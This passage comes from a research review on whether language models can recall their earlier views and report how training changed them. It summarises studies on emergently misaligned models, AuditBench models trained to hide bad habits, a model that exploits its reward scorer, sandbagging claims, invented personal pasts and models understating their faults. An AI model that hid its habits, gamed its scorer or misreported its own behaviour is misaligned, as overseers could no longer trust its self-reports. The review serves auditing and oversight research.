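Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on the secret-number game, in which a model replies only "DONE". Each game had ten numbered options. The experimenter's software, rather than the model, wrote the "DONE" and the answers to the five yes-or-no questions that followed. Every run of a game therefore reached the last question with the same transcript, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked.

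When the experimenter asked the model which of the ten options it had chosen, its answers were spread across all of them. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating such an answer as proof of an earlier choice.

The results were very different when the context contained a choice:

| What the context contained | The later answer |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly, then "DONE" | Spread across the ten options |
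| A statement that the secret choice was option 8 | About 99.9% of the answer probability went to option 8 |
| A choice that the model had made by random sampling, added to the history | Followed that choice in about 99% of cases |

These models can retain a secret choice if they have one. In a further test, they had to give the chosen option's value instead of its number, and they were right in all 160 cases.

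Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen an option. If the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason (that 8 is an even number), they gave that reason. If the choice had come from random sampling, they explained whichever option had been sampled. The two kinds of explanation look much the same, but only the first is retrieval, because in the second case there was no earlier reason to retrieve.

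This casts doubt on an apparent case of models secretly changing their minds. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models play guessing games with ten numbers or ten named things. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which target the model had selected, so that the question would not affect the game itself. They then calculated a drift rate:

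drift rate = number of times the reported target changed / number of turns

GPT-4o had a drift rate of 43% in the number game and 23% in the game with named things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its reported number on every turn. Every model changed its reported target in at least 94% of games. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' internal beliefs about the target were drifting.

Shkolnikov found similar drift when repeatedly questioning models that had only been told to choose, and almost none when the context stated a choice. Luo and colleagues likewise report that the shifting stops when the context includes the target. The studies agree fairly well on what models do but disagree about whether the models had a belief that could drift. Each question follows different text, which puts the model in a different state and can easily change its guess.

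Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its later answers close to its first one, which cut its drift rate from 37% to 14%. The training may have helped the model keep a hidden choice, but it could equally have taught it to make the same guess each time.

Shkolnikov's argument rules out only a choice that differs from run to run, so a model could still have a leaning that is the same in every run. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. In all eight subject areas, the finished assistant's answers were more concentrated on a single topic than those of the raw model from before *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The assistant had largely settled on a topic before writing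 its first word.

Opinions are probably more like these topics than like secret numbers. If a model rates a claim at about 70 whenever someone asks, it has a stable disposition before it has said anything, and it can describe that disposition correctly by answering the question again. If a long argument then lowers its rating to 40, answering again gives 40, and the model needs another way to recover its earlier rating.

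### A judgment stored before anyone asks for it

When a model answers a question about the past, it can use results it computed at the time but never wrote down, so it doesn't have to work everything out again from the transcript. As it processes each token, it computes internal results layer by layer, and the software keeps some of them in a cache. *Attention*, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier positions in the text, can draw on this cache when the model processes later tokens.

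The cache holds results that the same weights would compute again from the same text, so it isn't a separate long-term memory. If compaction replaces an old conversation with a summary, the model works from results computed on the summary. Cached results can help a model interpret text that is still in its context, but they don't recover text that has been removed.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B stores a judgment in this way. The model answered trivia questions and then said how confident it was. It could have worked out its confidence when asked, or assessed the answer automatically and looked up the assessment later. To tell which, the researchers examined the model's activity at the line break just after the answer. The request for a rating came later in the text, so this activity could not be a response to it.

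Copying the activity at the line break from a question Gemma was unsure about into one it was confident about lowered its stated confidence, although the question and answer in front of it had not changed. The opposite swap raised its confidence. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no comparable effect, so the activity at the line break seems to encode the confidence itself and not just the content of the answer.

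The researchers also blocked attention between parts of the text. They found that Gemma gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break, and reads it from there when it gives the rating. This is retrieval in a fairly strict sense, because the model makes an assessment before anyone asks for one and uses it later.

It probably isn't the whole process. When the researchers scrambled the model's internal record of the answer and restored only the line break, they recovered only part of the original confidence. They also prevented Gemma from reasoning in writing, which might have given it another way to judge its answer. Because Gemma rated its confidence immediately, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can pick out an old assessment from among newer ones. A model would need to do that if someone asked, after ten turns of argument, how sure it was at first.

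### Planting a word and an intention

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can tell that someone else wrote part of its reply. The experiment used 50 pairs of a random sentence and an unrelated word. For each pair, the steps were:

1. The model read the sentence, and Lindsey asked what word came to mind.
2. Lindsey filled in the reply with the unrelated word, such as "bread".
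3. Lindsey asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Claude Opus 4.1 typically said that the planted word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test while inserting the concept of bread into the model's internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that the concept produced in another context and added it while the model processed the sentence, before the planted word. The text stayed the same, but the model disowned the word less often and sometimes said that it had meant to say "bread".

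Two controls help explain this result. Inserting a concept unrelated to the planted word did not have the same effect, so a general disturbance wasn't enough. Inserting the right concept *after* the planted word, during the question about it, didn't work either. The model's answer therefore depended on its activity before the word appeared, and the model was not simply more likely to accept anything related to bread.

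So the model seems to have consulted a stored trace, but retrieval doesn't guarantee a true report. Its answer was false because it had never chosen to say "bread". Lindsey had planted the word and then planted evidence of an intention to say it. The model also made up explanations for why the word had come to mind, including one so strange that the model backed away from it.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded with odd words, while Claude Opus 4.5, as noted earlier, recognised only about 9% of planted preferences on trivial questions. The models and methods differed, but the results could also depend on how far the planted text was from what the model would have said. "Bread" is a very unlikely response to an unrelated sentence, whereas a model could easily express a preference for tea over coffee. A check that compares a reply with what the model was about to say would catch "bread" much more easily.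 It might also catch a rating altered from 70 to 20 but miss one altered from 70 to 60.

Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable. In a more direct test, Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might insert a "thought", and the model detected and named it only about 20% of the time under the best settings. Inserting patterns of activity is also unlike anything that happens to a model in ordinary use.

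### Rewriting the traces after the answer

G. and Lindsey tested a similar ability in Llama-3.1-70B, but they altered its stored traces after it had answered. They used pairs of requests, one general ("Think of a food...") and one specific ("Describe haggis..."). The model answered a request and then judged whether someone else had written the start of its answer.

The researchers gave the model the general request, then overwrote the cached results for that request with results computed from the specific one. The text didn't change, and neither did the cached results for the answer. The effect depended on what the answer said:

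- **The model had chosen its own topic.** Normally, it correctly said that nobody had planted the opening. After the overwrite, it said that someone had. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subject areas, although in some of them it depended on when they made the change.
- **The researchers had planted an opening about haggis.** Normally, the model detected it. Across the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. After the overwrite, this fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the other.

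The same kind of overwrite caused a false alarm in one case and hid a real intrusion in the other, so it is unlikely to have merely confused the model. The outcome depended on whether the answer fitted the stored traces of the request.

The overwrite worked even when applied just before the model began its verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it needs to, whereas Gemma assessed its confidence in advance. In principle, a single model could do both, retrieving how sure it was at the start and only later working out whether an old answer was its own.

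G. and Lindsey interpret the stored traces as the model's intention to discuss a topic. But the specific request names haggis, so its cached results would include haggis whether or not the model had formed a plan. A simpler possibility is that, after the overwrite, the model compared its answer with what the user appeared to have asked for. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses stored traces to judge its own past, but weaker evidence that they are traces of an intention.

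In the study, Llama was less certain about what to write next when a planted opening didn't match the topic it would have chosen. The researchers traced part of this kind of effect to an internal signal of surprise, but when they separated that signal from the rest of the overwrite, it had no effect on the model's verdict. A model can apparently react to a change in its record without using that reaction to answer questions about the change, a little like the people whose pupils widened at swaps they did not report.

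### Traces that a model denies

A model may also deny having a trace that researchers can find. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes inserting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. The researchers had written that exchange in advance, so the insertion could not change its wording. They then removed the concept and asked the model whether anyone had inserted one. The model could detect the insertion only through the cached results from the first exchange.

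At first the model seemed unable to reach its earlier state. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an insertion and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier internal activity and described previous research on the subject. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an insertion but only to 0.8% without one.

They also looked for the signal in the layers between the insertion and the final output. The model strongly favoured "yes" at around layer 60 of 64, but the last few layers weakened this signal. The information was present inside the model even when it answered "no".

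Some of it was quite specific. When the model had to choose from a list of nine concepts, the researchers could read the right one from a late layer nearly every time for programming, 89% of the time for death and 86% for truth, but never for cats or bread. They measured the overall result in *bits*, a unit of information. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly takes

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

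and the best prompt gave 1.66. That is about half the possible information, and random interference would have given roughly none.

The detection results need more caution. Inserting a concept barely changed the model's answers to easy factual questions, but changed its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the rise in "yes" answers may therefore come from a general disturbance when the model is unsure. The wording also had strange effects. A vague question with irrelevant filler text gave an accuracy of 84%, and the document that helped Qwen reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

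*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests one reason for the denials. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting an inserted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it made no false reports but detected only 10.8% of real insertions. When the researchers disabled the internal direction behind its refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 7.3%. Training that discourages a model from claiming to have thoughts may therefore also discourage it from reporting real internal evidence.

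The same study found that detecting a concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. If memory for positions works similarly, a model might detect that its view had changed without being able to name the old one. This is speculation, but a model's statement that it has no trace of an earlier state is weak evidence that none exists, especially if a different prompt would produce a different answer.

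### When an intervention misleads the researcher

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity can produce large effects for reasons other than the one being tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examined whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Four models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three of the four models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick that option. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations.

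The explanations might still have depended on the expert's opinion without mentioning it. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the internal activity that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Altering the activity along that direction changed the model's predictions as it started to explain itself. But a meaningless direction, found by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The change was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the explanation used a trace of the real cause.

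The study leaves open whether the explanations used the real cause. But it shows why researchers need to check that a particular trace matters, not just that interfering with the model changes its answer. Lindsey checked this with unrelated words, and Kumaran and colleagues did so with swaps between equally confident answers. An experiment on recalled positions would need a similar check. Inserting a trace of "strongly agree" should move the recalled position toward agreement, and inserting an unrelated trace should not.

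### Pretending not to know the outcome

If a model can't find its earlier position, it might try to work out what it would have said before it learned something or heard an argument. People are bad at this, and the hindsight bias in the Covid study is one example.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for a similar error, which counts a shift toward the true value as hindsight bias. Li, Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026). They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, forecasting questions about real events. Some outcomes were known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and others came after the latest.

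The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. They scored each forecast with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the probability that the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25, while a forecast of 90% for something that happened scores 0.01.

The models forecast much better on the events they had probably seen in training. If they could set their knowledge aside, they would have done about equally well on both sets of questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

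The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2's training data covers most of that period, while GPT-5.1's ends before it. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known. Knowledge of the outcomes is therefore a more likely explanation than question difficulty.

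Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning texts contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. Similarly, a model asked what it used to think could give a careful-looking account without mentioning a later argument that still affects its answer.

This differs from the human hindsight experiment because the models had not made forecasts in 2022 that they could later misremember. Li and colleagues tested only reconstruction, the step a model has to rely on when it has no record.

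### Asking a copy that never heard the argument

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) could check such reconstructions against the right answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also gave each model the same cases with race and gender removed, which showed what it would have answered without that information.

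Each answer is measured as the log odds of "yes" against "no". The table gives the average distance from the answer the model gave when it really did not have the information.

| What the model saw or had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate its answer if it hadn't known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
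| Judge only a version of the case with them removed, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A difference of 1.34 changes the odds by a factor of about 4 (e^1.34), and a difference of 5.46 by a factor of about 235. Asking the models to imagine not knowing therefore made their answers much less like the ones they gave when they didn't know. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they also changed how readily the models said yes to anyone.

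If the same thing happened with opinions, a model's reconstruction of its earlier view could be less accurate than repeating its current one. Suppose its original rating was 70 and its current rating is 40. A model that assumed nothing had changed would recall 40, which is 30 points too low. One that tried to undo the effect of the argument could overshoot and recall 105 on an unlimited scale, or 100 on this one. Recalling 100 would be 30 points too high, a recall bias of −1. The experiment tested two fairly old models on decisions about other people, so it doesn't establish how often this would happen.

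Unlike a person, a model can put a question to a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for doing this, and the copy could see only what the model chose to include. When asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. The models did not always hide this information from the copy, and about two-thirds of Qwen's questions in these cases still contained gendered pronouns.

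The researchers therefore also gave each model the answer from a properly blinded copy of itself. Both models usually adopted that answer, and their final answers came closer to the blinded ones than with any of the instructions alone. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else, and the copy was not told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it sided with the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor interpret this difference as knowing favouritism, because the model had the blinded answer and sometimes overrode it.

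A fresh copy of the model could also help recover an earlier position. If a model has moved from 70 to 40 during an argument, a copy that sees only the original question starts from the same point the model did. But the copy's answer is a new measurement, not a memory. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the copy might answer 66 or 73, and its reply would not establish that the original number was 70.

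### Inventing a past

Models sometimes describe a past when they had no earlier state. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied conversations in which a user shared a personal experience and invited the model to share one of its own. A reasoning model invented autobiographical details on about 40% of its turns, including pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

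How often the model made up a history depended heavily on the conversation. In Chen's first attempt, the user sought support but didn't invite the model to share anything, and the model almost never made one up. With material that invited more sharing, the rate was 22% even with only a plain assistant prompt, so the model wasn't just following instructions to play a character.

Telling the model in a single instruction that it had no personal past cut the rate of invented stories from 39% to 1%. An unrelated instruction of the same kind did not have this effect, which suggests that the content of the instruction mattered. The experiment did not test whether the model intended to mislead anyone, although Chen calls the stories deception. The model may simply have continued the conversation in the way the user invited.

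These stories show that a model can talk about its past in detail without drawing on any record of it, and that the prompt can easily change whether it does so. They aren't failures to recall an opinion, since there was no earlier opinion to recall. Instructing a model to deny having a past would be a poor remedy for faulty recall, because a model that rated a claim at 70 ten turns ago does have an earlier position, and denying it would be another false report.

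## What models report after training has changed them

Models have the most difficulty recalling an old position after fine-tuning. The model has no transcript to reread, and even a fresh copy of it has the new weights, so the copy starts from the new position. The old checkpoint may still exist, but the model can't query it on its own. Researchers have mostly asked fine-tuned models what they are like now, which is an easier question than what they used to think.

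### Early work on self-description

Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then changed a model's behaviour with further training and had it predict its answers again. Its predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the old, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised facts about its earlier self. But predicting current behaviour doesn't show whether a model can recall its earlier behaviour, and the experiment didn't ask the changed model what it would have said before the further training.

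Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without describing the habit. Some of the models could later describe it, although not reliably. Their weights evidently held information about the new habit that the models could put into words, but this does not show whether the weights also held information about the habits that training had replaced.

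### Models made harmful and then repaired

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, changed models twice and followed their self-descriptions throughout. They relied on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful much more broadly. The models were three sizes of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. The experiment had three stages:

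1. The researchers measured how harmful each original model was and how harmful it said it was.
2. They fine-tuned one version of each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code, then measured both versions again.
3. They fine-tuned the altered versions on the same kind of material with correct answers or secure code, and measured them once more.

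To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts and collected ten replies to each. Another model scored the replies, and only the worst of the ten counted. They measured self-assessment in four ways. Three were direct, such as having the model choose between "harmless" and "harmful" or rate itself on a scale. For the fourth, they told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German (or the reverse), then asked it an unrelated question and noted the language of its reply.

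The table gives averages over the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Bad training data | Measure | Original | After bad training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Wrong trivia | Self-assessment | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Insecure code | Self-assessment | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

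Models generally rated themselves as more harmful when they behaved more harmfully. Across all 15 models (three originals, six altered and six repaired), the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessed harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models identically. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful safety information by asking a model about itself, but warn against relying on it alone.

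The repaired trivia models support that warning. They still scored 0.43 for harmfulness but rated themselves at only 0.14. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is based on the worst of ten replies and the other is an average. It is fairer to compare how far each measure returned toward its original value. Harmfulness went 44% of the way back and self-assessment went 80%. The gap was widest in the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, where harmfulness went only 20% of the way back and self-assessment went 81%.

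In these models, self-description improved faster than behaviour. In one case, repairing the mid-sized model trained on insecure code reduced its harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.32, but its self-assessed harmfulness rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.31.

Part of the correlation may also come from a habit of answering questions wrongly, which the trivia training taught the models. If the right answer to "Do you consider yourself honest or dishonest?" is "honest", a model with this habit will tend to answer "dishonest", whether or not it has any insight into its behaviour. Retraining on correct answers would then restore the favourable self-description immediately, even if a provocative prompt could still draw out a harmful reply, which would produce the gap seen in the repaired models. This explanation is less plausible for the models trained on insecure code, whose self-assessments also rose, though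 by less. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to call itself misaligned as one more trained behaviour, without examining itself.

They also gave the models a questionnaire about moral opinions, which are closer to the positions this report is about. Scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and lower scores are closer to the side of each question that the original models favoured when describing themselves. For care versus harm, the trivia models' average score went from −0.43 to 0.15 after the bad training and back to −0.47 after the repair. But on equality it went from 0.09 to −0.03 and then to −0.13, and the purity score changed in almost the same way. On those two subjects, the repair moved the models further from their original answers, so a repaired model that said its moral views were back where they started would have been wrong.

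All the prompts printed in the paper's appendices are about what a model is like now or what it would do in some situation, not what it was like before. The experiment therefore has measurements from before and after a large change, but no record of what the models recalled about their earlier positions.

### Knowledge of one model or of AI in general

A model's self-description can be accurate without reflecting any special self-knowledge. If most AI assistants give in when a user pushes back, the self-description "I sometimes give in" will usually be right. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how much of a model's self-description is specific to that model.

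The researchers ran nine tests on twelve models from six companies, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and demographic bias. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. The models then had to predict their own rates. If a model gave in more often on law than on physics, a good self-prediction would show the same pattern. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

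The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A perfect prediction would score 1, and a useless one about 0.

| What the model had to go on | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions considerably, but asking the model about itself did not. The two questions worked about equally well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was too small to be statistically reliable. Other models' predictions about *themselves* were a better guide to the model than its own predictions, averaging 0.35. The average measured behaviour of the other models was better still, at 0.53.

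Part of the problem is that models deny their faults. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, so its predictions did not show which subjects it was weakest in. Across the tests in which a high rate is bad, models given only a description estimated their own rates to be 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than those of AI agents in general. Larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although Blandfort and Pawar caution that they could have missed a small improvement.

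They also gave models a record of their own past behaviour, made up of rates measured in other parts of the same test. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) reached 0.28 with the same record. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. A record helps any model that reads it, and there was no sign that a model recognises its own history.

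Blandfort and Pawar's results don't necessarily conflict with the 0.79 that Vaugrante and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models that training had made very different from one another, and asked each one a broad question. Blandfort and Pawar looked for the finer pattern of strengths and weaknesses within each model. Similarly, a person might know that they have become much angrier over the past year but not whether they lose their temper more often with colleagues or with neighbours. A change of opinion from 70 to 40 lies somewhere between these cases.

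A model's general picture of AI assistants could also produce something that looks like recall bias. Suppose a fine-tuned model has no trace of its old rating and answers 50 because that is its estimate of what an AI assistant would say. Neither its old view nor its new one affects the answer. If its rating had moved from 70 to 40, its recall bias would be (70 − 50) / (70 − 40) = 0.67, as if its recollection had shifted two-thirds of the way toward its current rating. If its rating had moved from 30 to 40, the same answer would give a recall bias of (30 − 50) / (30 − 40) = 2.

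### Reports that lag behind

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to train them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar showed each of four models a handful of example questions and fine-tuned it to state how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". They took the correct answers from measurements of the same model before this training.

The fine-tuning worked on kinds of question that the training had left out. But fine-tuning a model to describe itself also changes how it behaves, so by the end, the training answers no longer quite described the model. Blandfort and Pawar write that the fine-tuned Llama model "partly describes the model it *used to be*".

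This error is the opposite of recall bias, which shifts a model's report of its past view toward its present one. Here, the model reports its past view as its current one. A model that learned "I answer 70" and then drifted to 60 during the same training might still say 70 when asked for its current view. A developer would hear that nothing had changed. A model with a recall bias of 1 would also report no change, but it would be wrong about its past view instead of its present one.

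The evidence for this lag is weaker than the description suggests. Blandfort and Pawar measured how well each fine-tuned model's self-predictions matched its new behaviour and its old behaviour:

| Model | Match with new behaviour | Match with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.934 | 0.736 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.051 |
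| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.042 |

On these figures, Llama's self-predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour, so the paper's own example contradicts its claim. Only Qwen clearly appears to predict its old behaviour. The paper may have swapped the two columns of results, since its text fits the reverse order better. In that case, Llama would be the one that does this, not Qwen. Either way, one of the four models clearly does.

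The idea is still plausible because it follows from how the training works. Weights can preserve an old position if training teaches it as a fact, much as a person can know their childhood address without remembering the house. But the model would then report the old position as its current one. It could report the position as a memory only if it also had some sign that the position was out of date.

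Binder and colleagues found that models' self-predictions kept up with a change in their behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest why. A model can predict the first word of its next reply using much of the same processing that would produce the reply, so the prediction changes when the behaviour does. A rate over a hundred questions isn't present in any single reply, and the model may have to memorise it. Blandfort and Pawar's attempt to repeat Binder and colleagues' training fits this explanation. It raised Llama's accuracy in predicting single replies from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its reported and actual tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. An old position is more like the memorised rate than the next reply, because the model's current weights no longer produce it.

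### Training a model to describe what changed

Another approach is to train models to report the change itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced *diff interpretation tuning*. The "diff" is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method uses an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model and removed again. It works as follows:

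1. The researchers make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a different known change.
2. They attach the same adapter to all of these versions and train it until each version correctly describes its own change.
3. They attach the finished adapter to a new version, whose change it has never encountered, and ask the same question.

In the main test, each version brought up a particular topic, such as basketball or the Roman Senate, only if the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions, then tested it on another 100 by asking each one "What topic were you trained on?" without the code. A judge scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The fine-tuned weights therefore held information about the change that the model couldn't report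 without the adapter.

The skill was narrow. When the researchers used the topic adapter on versions trained on news stories, the score fell to 1.25. The method also recovered no secret codes in 100 attempts on any of the five models tested.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got the approach to work on a much wider range of behaviours. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training examples, including models that made up times of day or downplayed fire risks. They also added a training stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

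The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to reveal their hidden bad habits. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. Another model had learned dozens of tricks for exploiting the system that scored its answers. It reported 2 of 52 tricks without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the goal behind them.

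False reports are a serious weakness. A model with none of the behaviours in the adapter's training examples tends to claim one of them anyway, and Shenoy and colleagues found this especially common in the unaltered model. AuditBench models that did not deliberately underperform still claimed to in 15.8% of responses, compared with 33.0% for two models that did. A model that reports changes it never underwent makes the same kind of mistake as the students in the study-skills experiment.

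In a further experiment, Shenoy and colleagues took two habits and compared models that acquired them after the adapter's training with models that had them throughout. The models reported the newly acquired habits in 22% and 26% of responses, and the long-standing ones in only 8% and 10%. The adapter seems to have learned how the original model behaved and to report departures from that. If so, the comparison with the past depends on the adapter, which researchers added, and the fine-tuned model may have no record of its own earlier behavior.

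### Asking how a model differs from its source

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately trained each change into the model, but in practice changes are often side effects of training. A company might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer-service conversations and find that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) extended the method to such side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*.

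They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made from two source models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They ran 1,523 harmful requests through every model and its source, and scored how far each reply complied. For each type of request, such as fraud or cyberattacks, they calculated

safety shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of its source

A positive shift means the model became riskier. They then trained adapters that make the models describe this shift in words, and tested the models with questions such as how their safety had changed on content about weapons.

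This is the closest any of these studies comes to asking a model about its former self, because an answer about change implies an answer about the past:

recalled position = current position − reported change

If a model now scores 3 for compliance with fraud requests and says it has become riskier by 1 point, it implies that it used to score 2. (The models gave only broad answers such as "slightly riskier", so the implied position would be rough.)

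Without an adapter, the models were very bad at this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the choices were safer, unchanged and riskier, for fine-tuned models not used to train the adapter.

| Method | Qwen, familiar request types | Qwen, new request types | Gemma, familiar request types | Gemma, new request types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
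| Model asked directly | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Always the commonest answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| New adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

The unaided models did worse than random guessing in every column. A consistent bias or answers in the wrong format could have produced such low scores. Either way, a developer would have learned nothing useful by simply asking one of these models how its safety had changed.

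The adapter helped a great deal by comparison, but it only modestly beat always giving the most common answer. For Gemma and new types of request, its lead was less than one percentage point. The results were more encouraging when models described their changes in a few free-form paragraphs. Models with an adapter gave more complete and accurate accounts than those without one.

Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's inputs. Goel and colleagues had noted that their adapter had no access to the original model, but many fine-tuned models keep the original weights and store the fine-tuning as a separate addition. Each layer's output is then the sum of what the original weights produce and what the fine-tuning adds, and the new adapter receives the two parts separately. It can compare them, although the first part isn't exactly what the original model would produce, because the fine-tuning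 in earlier layers has already changed the input to the original weights. The new design did better than the standard one on average, but not on every measure.

Even an accurate answer here wouldn't demonstrate memory. All the Qwen models came from the same original model, so they had the same starting score for each type of request. During training, the adapter could learn those scores, estimate how risky a model is now, and report the difference. New types of request are a better test because the adapter couldn't have learned their starting scores directly. On these, it beat always giving the most common answer by 7.9 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma.

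A model's report of what training added may also reveal little about what training replaced. If training added a habit, such as mentioning basketball, the report is nearly enough to infer the earlier behavior, since the model presumably lacked the habit before. With an opinion, though, a model might correctly report that training pushed it toward a rating of 40 but be unable to report whether it started at 70 or 90.

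### Models with the same present and different pasts

The largest GPT-4.1 model in the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues shows why a model's accurate reports of its present traits are not evidence that it reports its past traits accurately. The original model scored 0.07 for harmfulness and rated itself at 0.00. Its score rose to 0.80 after bad trivia training, then fell to 0.18 after repair, when it again rated itself at 0.00.

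The two models give the same answer when asked what they are like now, and it is roughly right for both. Their answers should differ when they are asked whether they have ever been harmful, because only one of them has been. If each model inferred its past from its present traits, both would answer no, and the one that had been harmful would be badly wrong.

A correct answer about the past could be just as misleading. If a model's behaviour has changed but its self-description has not, as may have happened with Qwen, the model could correctly answer "What did you think before the update?" because it gives the same answer to every question about its views. A researcher would have to ask the same model about its current views to rule this out.

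## How to test a model's recall of its earlier position

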